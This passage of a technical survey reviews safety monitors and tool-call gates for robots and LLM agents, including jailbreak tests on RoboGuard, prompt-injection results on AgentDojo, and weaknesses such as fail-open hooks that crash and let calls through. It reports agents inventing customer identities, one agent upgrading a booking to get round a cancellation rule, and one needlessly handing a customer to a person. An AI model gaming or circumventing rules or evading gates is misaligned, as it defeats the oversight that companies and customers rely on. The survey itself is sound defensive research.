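| Automated attack, developed without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack with access to RoboGuard's rules and map | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any permitted tasks, such as finding a seat or counting chairs. But none of the ten indoor tasks required the robot to approach a person, so they hardly tested whether the rules were too strict.

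The team also ran RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with 35 harmful requests and ten permitted tasks. The automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot completed all the permitted tasks. Even if the 35 trials were independent, RoboGuard's true failure rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

In one example, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard generated a rule against approaching them and blocked the rest of the task. RoboGuard therefore keeps checking as the map changes, but it checks plans rather than individual movements.

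### Household tasks

RoboGuard did much worse in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of six monitors. The simulated robot could handle household objects, and the 300 unsafe instructions involved hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. In 82% of the unsafe trials under five kinds of attack, RoboGuard never intervened. With RoboGuard, the share of trials that ended in harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%.

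Wang and colleagues credit this fall to replanning, in which RoboGuard rejects a plan and the planner writes another. That can't be the whole explanation if their count of interventions is complete, because RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of trials but harm fell by 24 percentage points. With a different LLM as the planner, it intervened in about 7% of trials and harm fell by 18 points.

RoboGuard wrongly blocked 3.3% of safe instructions with this second planner. Its own processing averaged 7.6 seconds per safe task with the first planner.

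The original experiments counted unsafe plans and the benchmark counted harmful outcomes, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The type of hazard probably also matters, because RoboGuard's published rules mostly forbid going to places or inspecting things, while many household dangers depend on how the robot combines ordinary objects.

### Checking each action

Some hazards appear only during a task. Turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a metal fork inside, and a hot stove becomes a hazard if the robot leaves it on. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor that checks every action just before the robot performs it. Its timing rules specify a triggering action, a required response and the number of steps allowed between them. For example, if the robot turns on a stove and does not turn it off within two steps, the monitor inserts the missing action.

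In its developers' tests, this monitor reduced the execution of hazardous instructions from 84% to 4.8%, and the robot completed 89% of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues also found it the most protective of the six monitors, with harm in 5.8% of trials. But in their tests it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a monitor. Both teams took their tasks from the same collection, but the developers used planners that chose one action at a time, while Wang and colleagues used planners that wrote the whole sequence first. The rate of false blocks evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

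### Watching a plan being carried out

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a system that continues to monitor an action after it has begun. The planner can request only registered skills, such as grasping or navigation. Each skill comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and whether the robot can undo it. The system then works in four stages:

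1. An admission check decides whether the robot may use the skill in its present environment.
2. A policy check allows, modifies or denies the request, or refers it to a person. It might reduce the speed and force of a grasp if people are nearby.
3. A watcher monitors force, speed, location and progress while the robot acts.
4. If something goes wrong, a recovery program can retry, pause, return the robot to an earlier safe state or ask a person to take over.

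In 1,000 simulated trials, the first two stages stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same share as a "RoboGuard-style" plan checker the team built for comparison. The full system detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution, while the plan checker detected none. Unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases with the full system and in all cases with the plan checker.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. The team built the RoboGuard-style checker without monitoring during execution, so it could not have detected anything, whereas the real RoboGuard at least checks new plans against an updated map. The 61.3% detection rate also largely reflects the simulation's settings. The watcher detected each violation with a preset probability, which averaged 60% across four operating modes, and detection rose to 96.4% when the team set that probability to the maximum. The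 experiment shows how much a watcher of a given reliability would help, but it doesn't measure how reliable a watcher with real sensors would be.

The watcher did worst when a person came too close to the robot, detecting only 24.8% of these cases. The simulation enabled this check only in the mode for spaces shared with people, so choosing the wrong mode could disable one of the most important protections.

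A plan check can prevent the first dangerous movement, but it may lack information that becomes available later. Execution monitoring can use that information, but by then the robot may already have dropped an object or entered a room, and a recovery program cannot undo every such action.

### Why a collision filter is still necessary

RoboGuard checks `goto` as a single command, but the robot carries it out as a long series of motor commands. RoboGuard may correctly allow a trip to an empty region, but someone may then step in front of the robot on the way. The published rules contain no speeds or braking distances, and Ravichandran and colleagues note that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

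Language models are also too slow for this job. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from the same research group. CORE uses a language model that accepts images to derive rules from the robot's camera, and a safety filter based on a control barrier function to enforce them. The model takes about 4.1 seconds per image, while the filter adjusts the robot's movement every 0.1 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot travels about four metres while the model analyses one image, but only 10 centimetres between adjustments.

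Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check is enough because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms and bring water if needed. Before the robot sets off, a monitor can check that the plan follows the instruction and respects residents' privacy. Current information about the building may then show that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. A filter can limit the force of the robot's arm, or stop the robot for a resident who enters the corridor, only while the robot is moving.

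If the three checks succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three checks that are each 99% reliable therefore give at least 97% reliability overall. If the motion check is 80% reliable, overall reliability cannot exceed 80%, even with perfect plan and environment checks. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and Bensalem and colleagues note that updating the language model means measuring them again.

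### Harm without a collision

A collision filter could stop the robot from driving into a person, but it would not prevent most of the other harmful behaviours in RoboGuard's tests. A robot can block an emergency exit by parking in front of it, or secretly watch someone from a safe distance. A filter that depends only on positions and speeds also cannot distinguish a robot carrying a bomb from one carrying groceries if both move the same way.

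The experiments with CORE show this limitation in a simpler form. The team chose tasks that required more than avoiding obstacles, such as staying out of an area marked off by traffic cones. CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe runs in simulation and 13 of 15 on a real four-legged robot, while a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. When a language model had to write the rules in advance, without seeing the scene, the system prevented only five of the 30 simulated runs. CORE failed when the model misjudged the scene or recognised a hazard too late, or when the software misplaced or missed the hazard. The filter that enforced the rules caused none of the failures.

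CORE recognises dangerous places but does not check why a user wants the robot to go somewhere. RoboGuard's trusted model cannot check this either, because it never receives the user's instruction. This protects the model from manipulation, but it limits RoboGuard to checking the commands, places and objects in a plan. A harmful errand that used only permitted ones would pass both the plan check and the collision filter.

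## Rule checks before an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent that works only with software acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as sending an email or refunding an order. A gate checks each request before the program carries it out. The gate needs no collision filter beneath it because the agent has no motors. Companies can turn many of their written policies into tests on these requests, and recent experiments have measured how well such tests work and what agents do after the gate blocks a request.

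### How a gate intercepts a tool call

A language model produces only text, so to cancel a booking it writes a request such as `cancel_reservation("RES123")`. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the matching program and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A gate is code in the harness that checks the tool's name and arguments against a set of rules before the program runs. If the gate blocks the call, the harness skips the program and gives the model a refusal message instead of a result. The model can then propose something else. The model is the primary controller here, and the backup action is usually to do nothing.

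Claude Code, a coding agent, lets users install checks called hooks. In an example from Anthropic, its developer, a script searches each command for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If the script finds it, Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the command still has to pass the normal permission checks. Searching for one phrase misses other ways of deleting a folder, and operating-system limits handle those better.

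### A rule for refunds

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A shop that wants no refund before the customer's identity is verified could write:

```
rule @refund_needs_identity
trigger issue_refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is any call to the refund tool, and the exclamation mark means "not". A rule with several conditions applies only when all of them are true. The enforcement `stop` ends the agent's task. The alternatives are asking the user for approval, running a fixed action such as an identity check, and telling the model which rule it broke so that it can choose a different action.

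If every refund goes through the gate and the condition is correct, no unverified refund can happen, whatever the model outputs. But a programmer still has to write the `identity_verified` function. It could return "true" when the agent reports that it has verified the customer, when a lookup tool has found a customer record, or when the customer has supplied details that match the record. The shop's policy requires the last of these, but the rule would look the same in all three cases.

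### AgentSpec's results in three domains

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. They wrote one set of rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model write another.

| Agent | Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 750 risky instructions | Flagged over 90% of risky programs | Stopped 87% of risky cases |
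| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | No hazardous task completed | 96% precision, 71% recall |
| Self-driving system | 8 scenarios that led to traffic offences | No offences | Prevented offences in 5 of 8 |

The code agent ignored or refused many of the instructions and tried to run 422 programs. AgentSpec flagged 333 of them for a person to inspect. Another 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested bug. Excluding those 58, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs themselves and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one alert in six was a false alarm.

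With AgentSpec, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without it. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule took less than three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for agents that need ten seconds or more per task.

The team wrote the manual rules from the risk descriptions in the same collections it used for testing. The results therefore show that the language can express these rules, but not that a programmer would think of the right ones for a new job. The rules o1 wrote give some idea of the possible mistakes. For protected files, o1 tended to list only the files in its examples, leaving similar files unprotected. Given the vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

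### Language models as verifiers

A company can have a language model check each call against the policy instead of writing such functions. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. The agent has access to a database and must follow a written policy. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

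The team ran 2,970 conversations with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (about 9 billion). In the basic version, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. In two other versions, the same model also served as planner and verifier. The verifier in one of these received the policy's rules explicitly. After a rejection, the agent saw the verifier's criticism and could try again.

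The paper separates three rates:

- **Success rate (SR):** the share of conversations that end with the correct database.
- **Safe success rate (SSR):** the share that end with the correct database and contain no policy violation.
- **Unsafe success rate (USR):** SR minus SSR, the share that reach the right result by breaking a rule.

The table compares the basic agent with the version whose verifier had the explicit rules.

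| Model and domain | SR, basic | SR, verifier | SSR, basic | SSR, verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost. The "tax" in the title is this extra cost. The SSR exceeded 5% in only one setting, reaching 5.3% when GLM-4-9B served airline customers with the more general verifier.

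Yet Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B, used as a verifier, intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant calls in the retail tests. Invented identities explain much of this result. In one conversation with the basic agent, a customer did not want to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the database accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success. An audit found made-up identifiers or other data in 93.7% of this model's retail conversations. The verifier's published instructions required it to approve every identity lookup, the kind of call through which invented identities enter the system, because the agent needs lookups to verify customers.

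### Blocks without hard enforcement

After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal even if it still broke the rules, so the experiment did not test hard enforcement. This happened in 28 conversations, less than 1.5% of those with a verifier. When the team recalculated the results as if the system had ended these conversations, they lost only one success. Most violations must therefore have reached the database because the verifier approved them.

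The agents recovered poorly from blocks. After most kinds of block, they went on to complete between 6% and 26% of tasks, counting those in which they broke a rule elsewhere. For a narrower group of safety rejections, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 8 of 25 airline cases (32%) and none of the three retail cases.

These figures look less bad given that the agents struggled with the tasks even when the verifier did not interrupt them. Conversations with no rejections or technical errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with only rejections and 7.7% for those with both rejections and technical errors, such as badly formatted calls.

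*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls the gap between blocked actions and safe success its most consequential single-study finding, but rates the evidence "Very Low" in certainty because nobody has replicated it. Its table summarises the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but in the original figures the SSR was at least as high with a verifier as without one in every setting. The original experiment shows that small models with an unreliable verifier rarely finish a task by the rules, and that checking them uses at least twice as many tokens.

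### Deterministic gates that raise task success

Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier's judgement with ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier tool result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested deterministic gates of this general kind on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each gate is a function

g(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

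It calls no language model and changes nothing in the database. The same call in the same state always gets the same verdict.

The airline's tools in this benchmark are permissive. The cancellation tool, for instance, cancels any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. The agent receives no error message and may tell the customer that all went well. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

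Four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 trials. A second set of 750 trials with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. Blocking can raise success here because a forbidden cancellation makes the final database wrong, and the agent usually cannot reverse it. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

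Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. To find out which gates blocked calls correctly, the team compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The table shows the four gates.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
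| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage rules | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time because somebody had encoded the policy badly, although its verdicts were perfectly reproducible. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all the improvement to the cancellation gate. However, removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only two points, while removing any other raised it by three to six, so each gate's contribution is uncertain.

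The cancellation gate was especially useful against deception because it uses the booking record rather than the customer's account. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

In all five attempts at another task, the agent kept running into the same refusal from the gate until it failed. The gates also didn't help in the retail domain, where the tools themselves block forbidden changes. Success on eight tasks there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be chance, but the team attributes it largely to a bug in a gate. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the airline gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The team has not replicated this result, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage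 points.

The team wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on all of the benchmark's tasks, with no held-out set. Some of the gain may also come from the refusal messages, because they describe what the agent did wrong.

### Plans verified before the first call

A single-call gate leaves it to the agent to find a permitted way forward. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the agent a checked plan for this purpose. They first had a language model translate each written policy into logical formulas, then corrected them by hand, which took a few hours per domain. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of a booking before cancelling it:

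for every call cancel(r), there is an earlier call no_flown(r) that returned "true"

where r is the reservation. When a request arrives, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. Its draft might look up the reservation, check whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and then either cancel or refuse. Dafny, a program for checking mathematical proofs about software, examines every path through the plan and tests three properties:

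1. Every call meets the tool's requirements, such as a positive payment amount.
2. The plan cannot get stuck before reaching an end point.
3. Every path obeys the policy's formulas.

The draft fails the third test because one path reaches the cancellation without the flown-status check. SOTERIA returns the error to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes completely, SOTERIA uses the best one.

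A runtime monitor adds each proposed call to the record of past calls and evaluates the formulas on the result. It blocks the call if the extended record would violate a formula, so safety does not depend on fully verifying the plan or on the agent following it. The agent also sees the plan's remaining steps, which SOTERIA updates as results arrive. After a block, the agent can look there for a permitted next step instead of guessing.

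### A 1.7-fold gain and no violations

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 airline, retail and office-software tasks with four language models, comparing it with AgentSpec, two other kinds of guardrail and no guardrail. SOTERIA had no policy violations in the main tests, while no competitor avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks in any setting. Counting only tasks completed without a violation, SOTERIA's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best competitor in each setting. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, reached 88% on the airline tasks with SOTERIA, 56% with AgentSpec and 52% with no guardrail. The very low safe success rates of the small models in *The Verifier Tax* are not typical of all agents.

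The 1.7-fold gain depends on how He and colleagues define success. A competitor gets no credit for a completed task if it broke one of their formulas, and some of these require good habits, such as reading a file back after writing it. If every completed task counts, SOTERIA's average advantage over the best competitor in each setting is about 1.2-fold, based on the published figures. Opus completed 30% of the office tasks with no guardrail and 19% with SOTERIA.

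The table shows safe success on the airline tasks as the components were added one at a time. The share of tasks without violations is in brackets.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% (74%) | 32% (54%) |
| Plus verification | 46% (80%) | 32% (56%) |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 50% (80%) | 38% (58%) |
| Plus runtime monitor | 60% (100%) | 62% (100%) |

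The monitor prevented all violations and produced the largest increase in safe success. Verifying the plan in advance made little difference by itself.

SOTERIA's advantage over AgentSpec is also less certain than the main results suggest. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. In the main airline test with this model, SOTERIA cost about 12 cents per task and AgentSpec 3 cents, mainly because SOTERIA writes a new plan at each conversation turn.

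The absence of violations means that the agents never broke the formulas the monitor enforced. He and colleagues corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, but the formulas may still be weaker than the policy. For example, the retail authentication rule requires only an earlier call to one of two customer-lookup tools, so the "John Doe" lookup would satisfy it. A refund to the wrong person could therefore count as compliant.

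### Judged and deterministic checks

The three experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of a violation, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. Blocking may have had such different effects because the calls were checked differently. The verifiers in *The Verifier Tax* were language models, which could approve a forbidden call in one conversation and reject a permitted one in the next. The gates in the other two experiments were programs, and a correctly written program blocks the same forbidden call every time.

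A program can enforce a rule only if it can decide from the call, the database and the record of past calls whether the call complies. It can check whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, but not whether an apology is sincere. A deterministic check is also useful because someone can count its errors and repair it, as the baggage gate shows.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gate can also crash, run out of time or fail to reach a decision. It fails open if the action then goes ahead and fails closed if the action is blocked. NASA's Safeguard fails closed before take-off, because the drone cannot fly until Safeguard clears it.

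The gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open, meaning that if a gate's code produces an error, the harness records it and lets the call through. This avoids false blocks from faulty gates. A 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes similar behaviour for hooks. A hook script blocks a tool call by returning the number 2 as its exit code when it finishes. With any other error code, the call goes ahead, so a hook that crashes because of a typo may fail to block anything.

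Failing open is reasonable for a gate meant to catch honest mistakes. It is incompatible with a hard guarantee, because an attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate can get any action past it. Accepting a call after three rejections is weaker still, because the system then allows a call that a working verifier has rejected.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that permanently blocks a tool call when retries run out and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the conversation and of the gate's reasons for rejecting the call. This keeps the rule enforced, but someone has to be available to answer the alert.

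### What agents do after a block

A refusal is more useful if it tells the agent which requirement the call did not meet. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares bare refusals with refusals that include this explanation. With bare refusals, agents often repeated the same call, and the smallest model tried each forbidden action about 1.9 times on average. With explanations, the number of blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719, and agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

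An agent can recover from a blocked call only if the rules leave it a permitted way to continue. If it tries to change a booking before verifying the customer, it can ask for the missing details and repeat the call. If the policy always forbids a refund, the agent should refuse the customer or hand over to a person. An agent that treats this outcome as a failure may look for a way around the rule. In one of SOTERIA's comparison runs, an agent with no guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The run received full marks on the benchmark. A gate that checked only the fare class at cancellation would also have approved the call.

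Agents can also be too cautious. On one retail task, Opus without a guardrail made 11 tool calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making a permitted exchange. With SOTERIA's plan, it completed the exchange. Part of SOTERIA's gain therefore comes from showing the agent what it may do, rather than from blocking calls.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

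A gate can protect a database just by refusing a tool call, because the contents normally stay the same until some program changes them. If the gate refuses an agent's request to delete a customer's account, for example, the account remains. This fallback needs no model of the agent or its environment. Auto GCAS, by contrast, needs a recovery manoeuvre because ignoring the pilot's commands would not stop a dive.

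Blocking a forbidden call may not prevent harm once a task is half finished. Suppose a customer wants to switch to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, which the policy permits, and then tries to pay for the new one with a card that is not in the customer's profile. The gate correctly blocks the payment, but the customer now has no flight, and the old seat may be gone. The booking was already outside the safe set before any rule was broken, like the robot 10.5 metres from the wall. A gate that checks one call at a time cannot detect this. The agent should have checked the payment method before cancelling.

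Waiting can also do harm by itself, for example when a reserved fare expires or a payment deadline passes.

A plan check can prevent some of these situations if the rules describe acceptable end states. In SOTERIA's example, a cancellation procedure must end with the reservation either cancelled or unchanged. A similar rule for the flight change would require that the customer end up with either the old booking or the new one.

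Another approach is to undo completed steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, a database technique that divides a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an action that reverses it. If a later step fails, the system runs the reversing actions. *Atomix* (2026) shows the limits of this approach with a travel booking. The agent can release a flight hold for a refund and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend a confirmation email.

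An agent should take irreversible steps last. *Cordon* (2026) enforces this by making reversible changes in a separate copy of the data and holding outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before releasing anything, so a sequence blocked at this check has no outside effects. But some tasks need an outside response before they can continue. For example, if the agent must know whether a hotel has accepted a booking before it chooses a flight, it can't hold the booking request in the outbox until the end.

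*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks the results of each tool call for harm that has already happened. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the system instructs the agent to delete the copy and look for others. The system detected over 90% of incidents in tests with three types of agent, and more than 95% of its repairs succeeded. After a repair, it ends the original task, so somebody still has to finish what the customer asked for.

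## Which rules a monitor can enforce on an AI agent

A gate on tool calls can enforce some rules without error, while others depend on a judgement that is sometimes wrong. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out where the line runs, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. The assistant must follow three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
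- It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

### Exact and judged predicates

A predicate is a yes-or-no test, such as "would this transfer exceed today's limit?" The gate can answer that one by arithmetic. It keeps a running total s for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of amount v only if

s + v ≤ c

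where c is the cap. If the cap is $500 and the recipient has already received $450, the gate allows another $50 but blocks $51. For the revocation rule, it needs only a single flag that changes when the user revokes access.

These checks are exact, but only for the data they use. The gate needs a clock that the agent cannot change, and it treats two accounts as two recipients even if they belong to the same person.

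A program can also check part of the personal data rule exactly, by looking up the recipient in the approved list. Recognising personal data is harder. A pattern search finds phone numbers, but "my neighbour who had the heart operation in May" may identify someone without a name or a number. Ray therefore uses a language model as a judge to give each proposed call a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks calls that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. For each miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any method can achieve with the same information.

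A company could avoid the judge by banning all emails to unapproved recipients. A gate can enforce that stricter rule exactly, but the rule also blocks harmless messages.

### Bad prefixes

Ray's theorem concerns the order of actions over time. A trace is a sequence of actions, and a rule P is the set of all infinite traces that it permits. A bad prefix is a finite beginning that no later action can put right. P is a safety property if every forbidden trace x has one:

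x ∉ P ⇒ for some n, no continuation of x₁ … xₙ is in P

A bad prefix for the daily cap ends with the transfer that exceeds the limit, and one for the revocation rule ends with the first message after the user has revoked access. The rule about personal data is also a safety property, since its bad prefixes end with the email that breaks the rule. It differs from the other two only in that the gate cannot reliably detect that email.

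In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor works by watching a program and stopping it before a violation, it can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends this result to gates on tool calls. These calls may have irreversible effects, and their arguments can take unlimited values.

### What a gate can enforce

The theorem requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. A sound gate ensures that the executed actions never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate never blocks or changes an action of an agent that follows the rule.

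Except for a rule that forbids every trace, a gate can meet both requirements for a rule exactly when two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate must be able to compute whether a record of actions contains a bad prefix, using any exact predicates available to it.

These conditions are sufficient because a gate can store the record of executed actions and block any call that would create a bad prefix if added to it. The record starts out good and stays good, since permitted calls don't create a bad prefix and blocked calls aren't added. The gate never interferes with an agent that follows the rule, because such an agent never proposes a call that would complete a bad prefix.

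Both conditions are necessary. Suppose some forbidden trace x has no bad prefix. Then every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a permitted trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, the actions so far could always belong to a permitted trace, so a transparent gate must allow each one. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks the rule, so the rule must be a safety property. The gate must also be able to recognise bad prefixes, because a sound and transparent gate lets a whole sequence through unchanged only if the sequence has no bad prefix.

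The proof needs no model of the agent or the outside world, because blocking a call always leaves the record unchanged. It therefore guarantees only that the agent's actions follow the rule, not that their consequences are acceptable. It would not help the customer whose agent has cancelled one flight and cannot pay for the next.

Enforcing a rule can also be easier than checking whether it makes sense. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether the set would ever block anything. For a more restricted class of rules, which includes the daily cap and the revocation rule, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. Among other restrictions, counters in this class may only rise, and a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed limit. A company that wants to check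 its rules for mistakes therefore has a reason to keep them simple.

### A rule that no gate can enforce

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. Even after 1,000 unrelated actions, the confirmation could still come. The gate must allow or block the payment before it is clear whether the agent will confirm it, so it risks either allowing a payment that is never confirmed or stopping an agent that would have confirmed.

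In earlier theory, the monitor could get around this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived. Like the email outbox in the previous section, this fails if the confirmation depends on the payment having gone through.

Designers can choose a stricter rule instead, such as "after a payment, do nothing else until you have confirmed it". This is a safety property, because a payment followed by any action other than the confirmation is a bad prefix. A gate can enforce it by blocking all other actions until the agent confirms, but it can't make the agent confirm. Similarly, a gate can't enforce a deadline. If the agent must confirm within an hour and doesn't, the rule is broken when the hour ends, and there is no action for the gate to block.

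### How small miss rates add up

For a judged rule, the relevant question is how likely a violation is over a whole task. Let q be the share of proposed calls that violate the rule, β the share of those violations that the judge misses, and H the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With 5% of proposals violating the rule and 5% of those missed, a violation gets through at 0.25% of steps. Over 100 steps, the risk is

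R = 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

and over 1,000 steps it is about 92%. To keep the risk over 100 steps to 1%, the judge could miss only about one violation in 500. If an attacker controlled the agent and made every proposal a violation, a judge that missed 5% of them would let at least one through in 99.4% of 100-step tasks.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misjudges one email may misjudge ten similar ones, which concentrates the violations in fewer tasks and makes the formula overstate the risk. If the rates are right, the risk in the first example cannot exceed 100 × 0.25% = 25%, however the errors depend on each other.

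### The threshold that blocked everything

Conformal prediction, which sets error margins for camera-based position estimates, can also set the judge's threshold. Given the scores of n known violations and a tolerated miss rate δ for a single step, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is 0, the method cannot certify any threshold, and the gate has to block every call.

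Ray tried this with 23 judges on material from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents with email, banking and other tools obey instructions planted by an attacker. The permitted examples were 97 user tasks, and the violations were 35 goals that an attacker might plant. Each calibration used half of them, or at most 18 violations. At a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the method needs at least 19. With 18, (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95 rounds down to 0, so the gate blocked everything with all 23 judges, regardless of their quality.

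At a tolerated miss rate of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted tasks. At a tolerated rate of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, which is above the tolerated rate.

Longer tasks require much more calibration data. Keeping the risk over 100 steps to 5% in this way requires a miss rate of at most 0.05% per step, and calibrating the gate to that rate takes at least 1,999 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single calls avoids the hundredfold increase, but it requires recorded tasks that are statistically interchangeable with future ones.

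The judges in this test saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation. That may not be enough context, because whether a call is permitted can depend on who asked for it. In a separate test, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of identical calls. In one version of each pair the user had requested the call, and in the other the request came from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

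An attacker may also be able to make a violation look harmless by altering the text that a judge reads. Calibration on ordinary examples does not protect against this. The daily cap and the revocation rule do not have this weakness, because checking them does not require interpreting text.

### Gates on a running agent

Ray then put judges between a small language-model agent and its tools in AgentDojo. The gate dropped any tool call whose score reached the threshold. The agent attempted 949 combinations of task and attack in each condition.

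| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. The 7B judge's smaller improvement could be due to chance. Because the thresholds differ, the table doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge.

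Much of the protection came simply from blocking so many calls. Blocking calls at random, at the same rate in each group of tasks, would have let about 14 attacks succeed, assuming that each attack needed one call and the agent never retried. The judge did better than random blocking, but by less than the fall from 45 to 4 successful attacks suggests.

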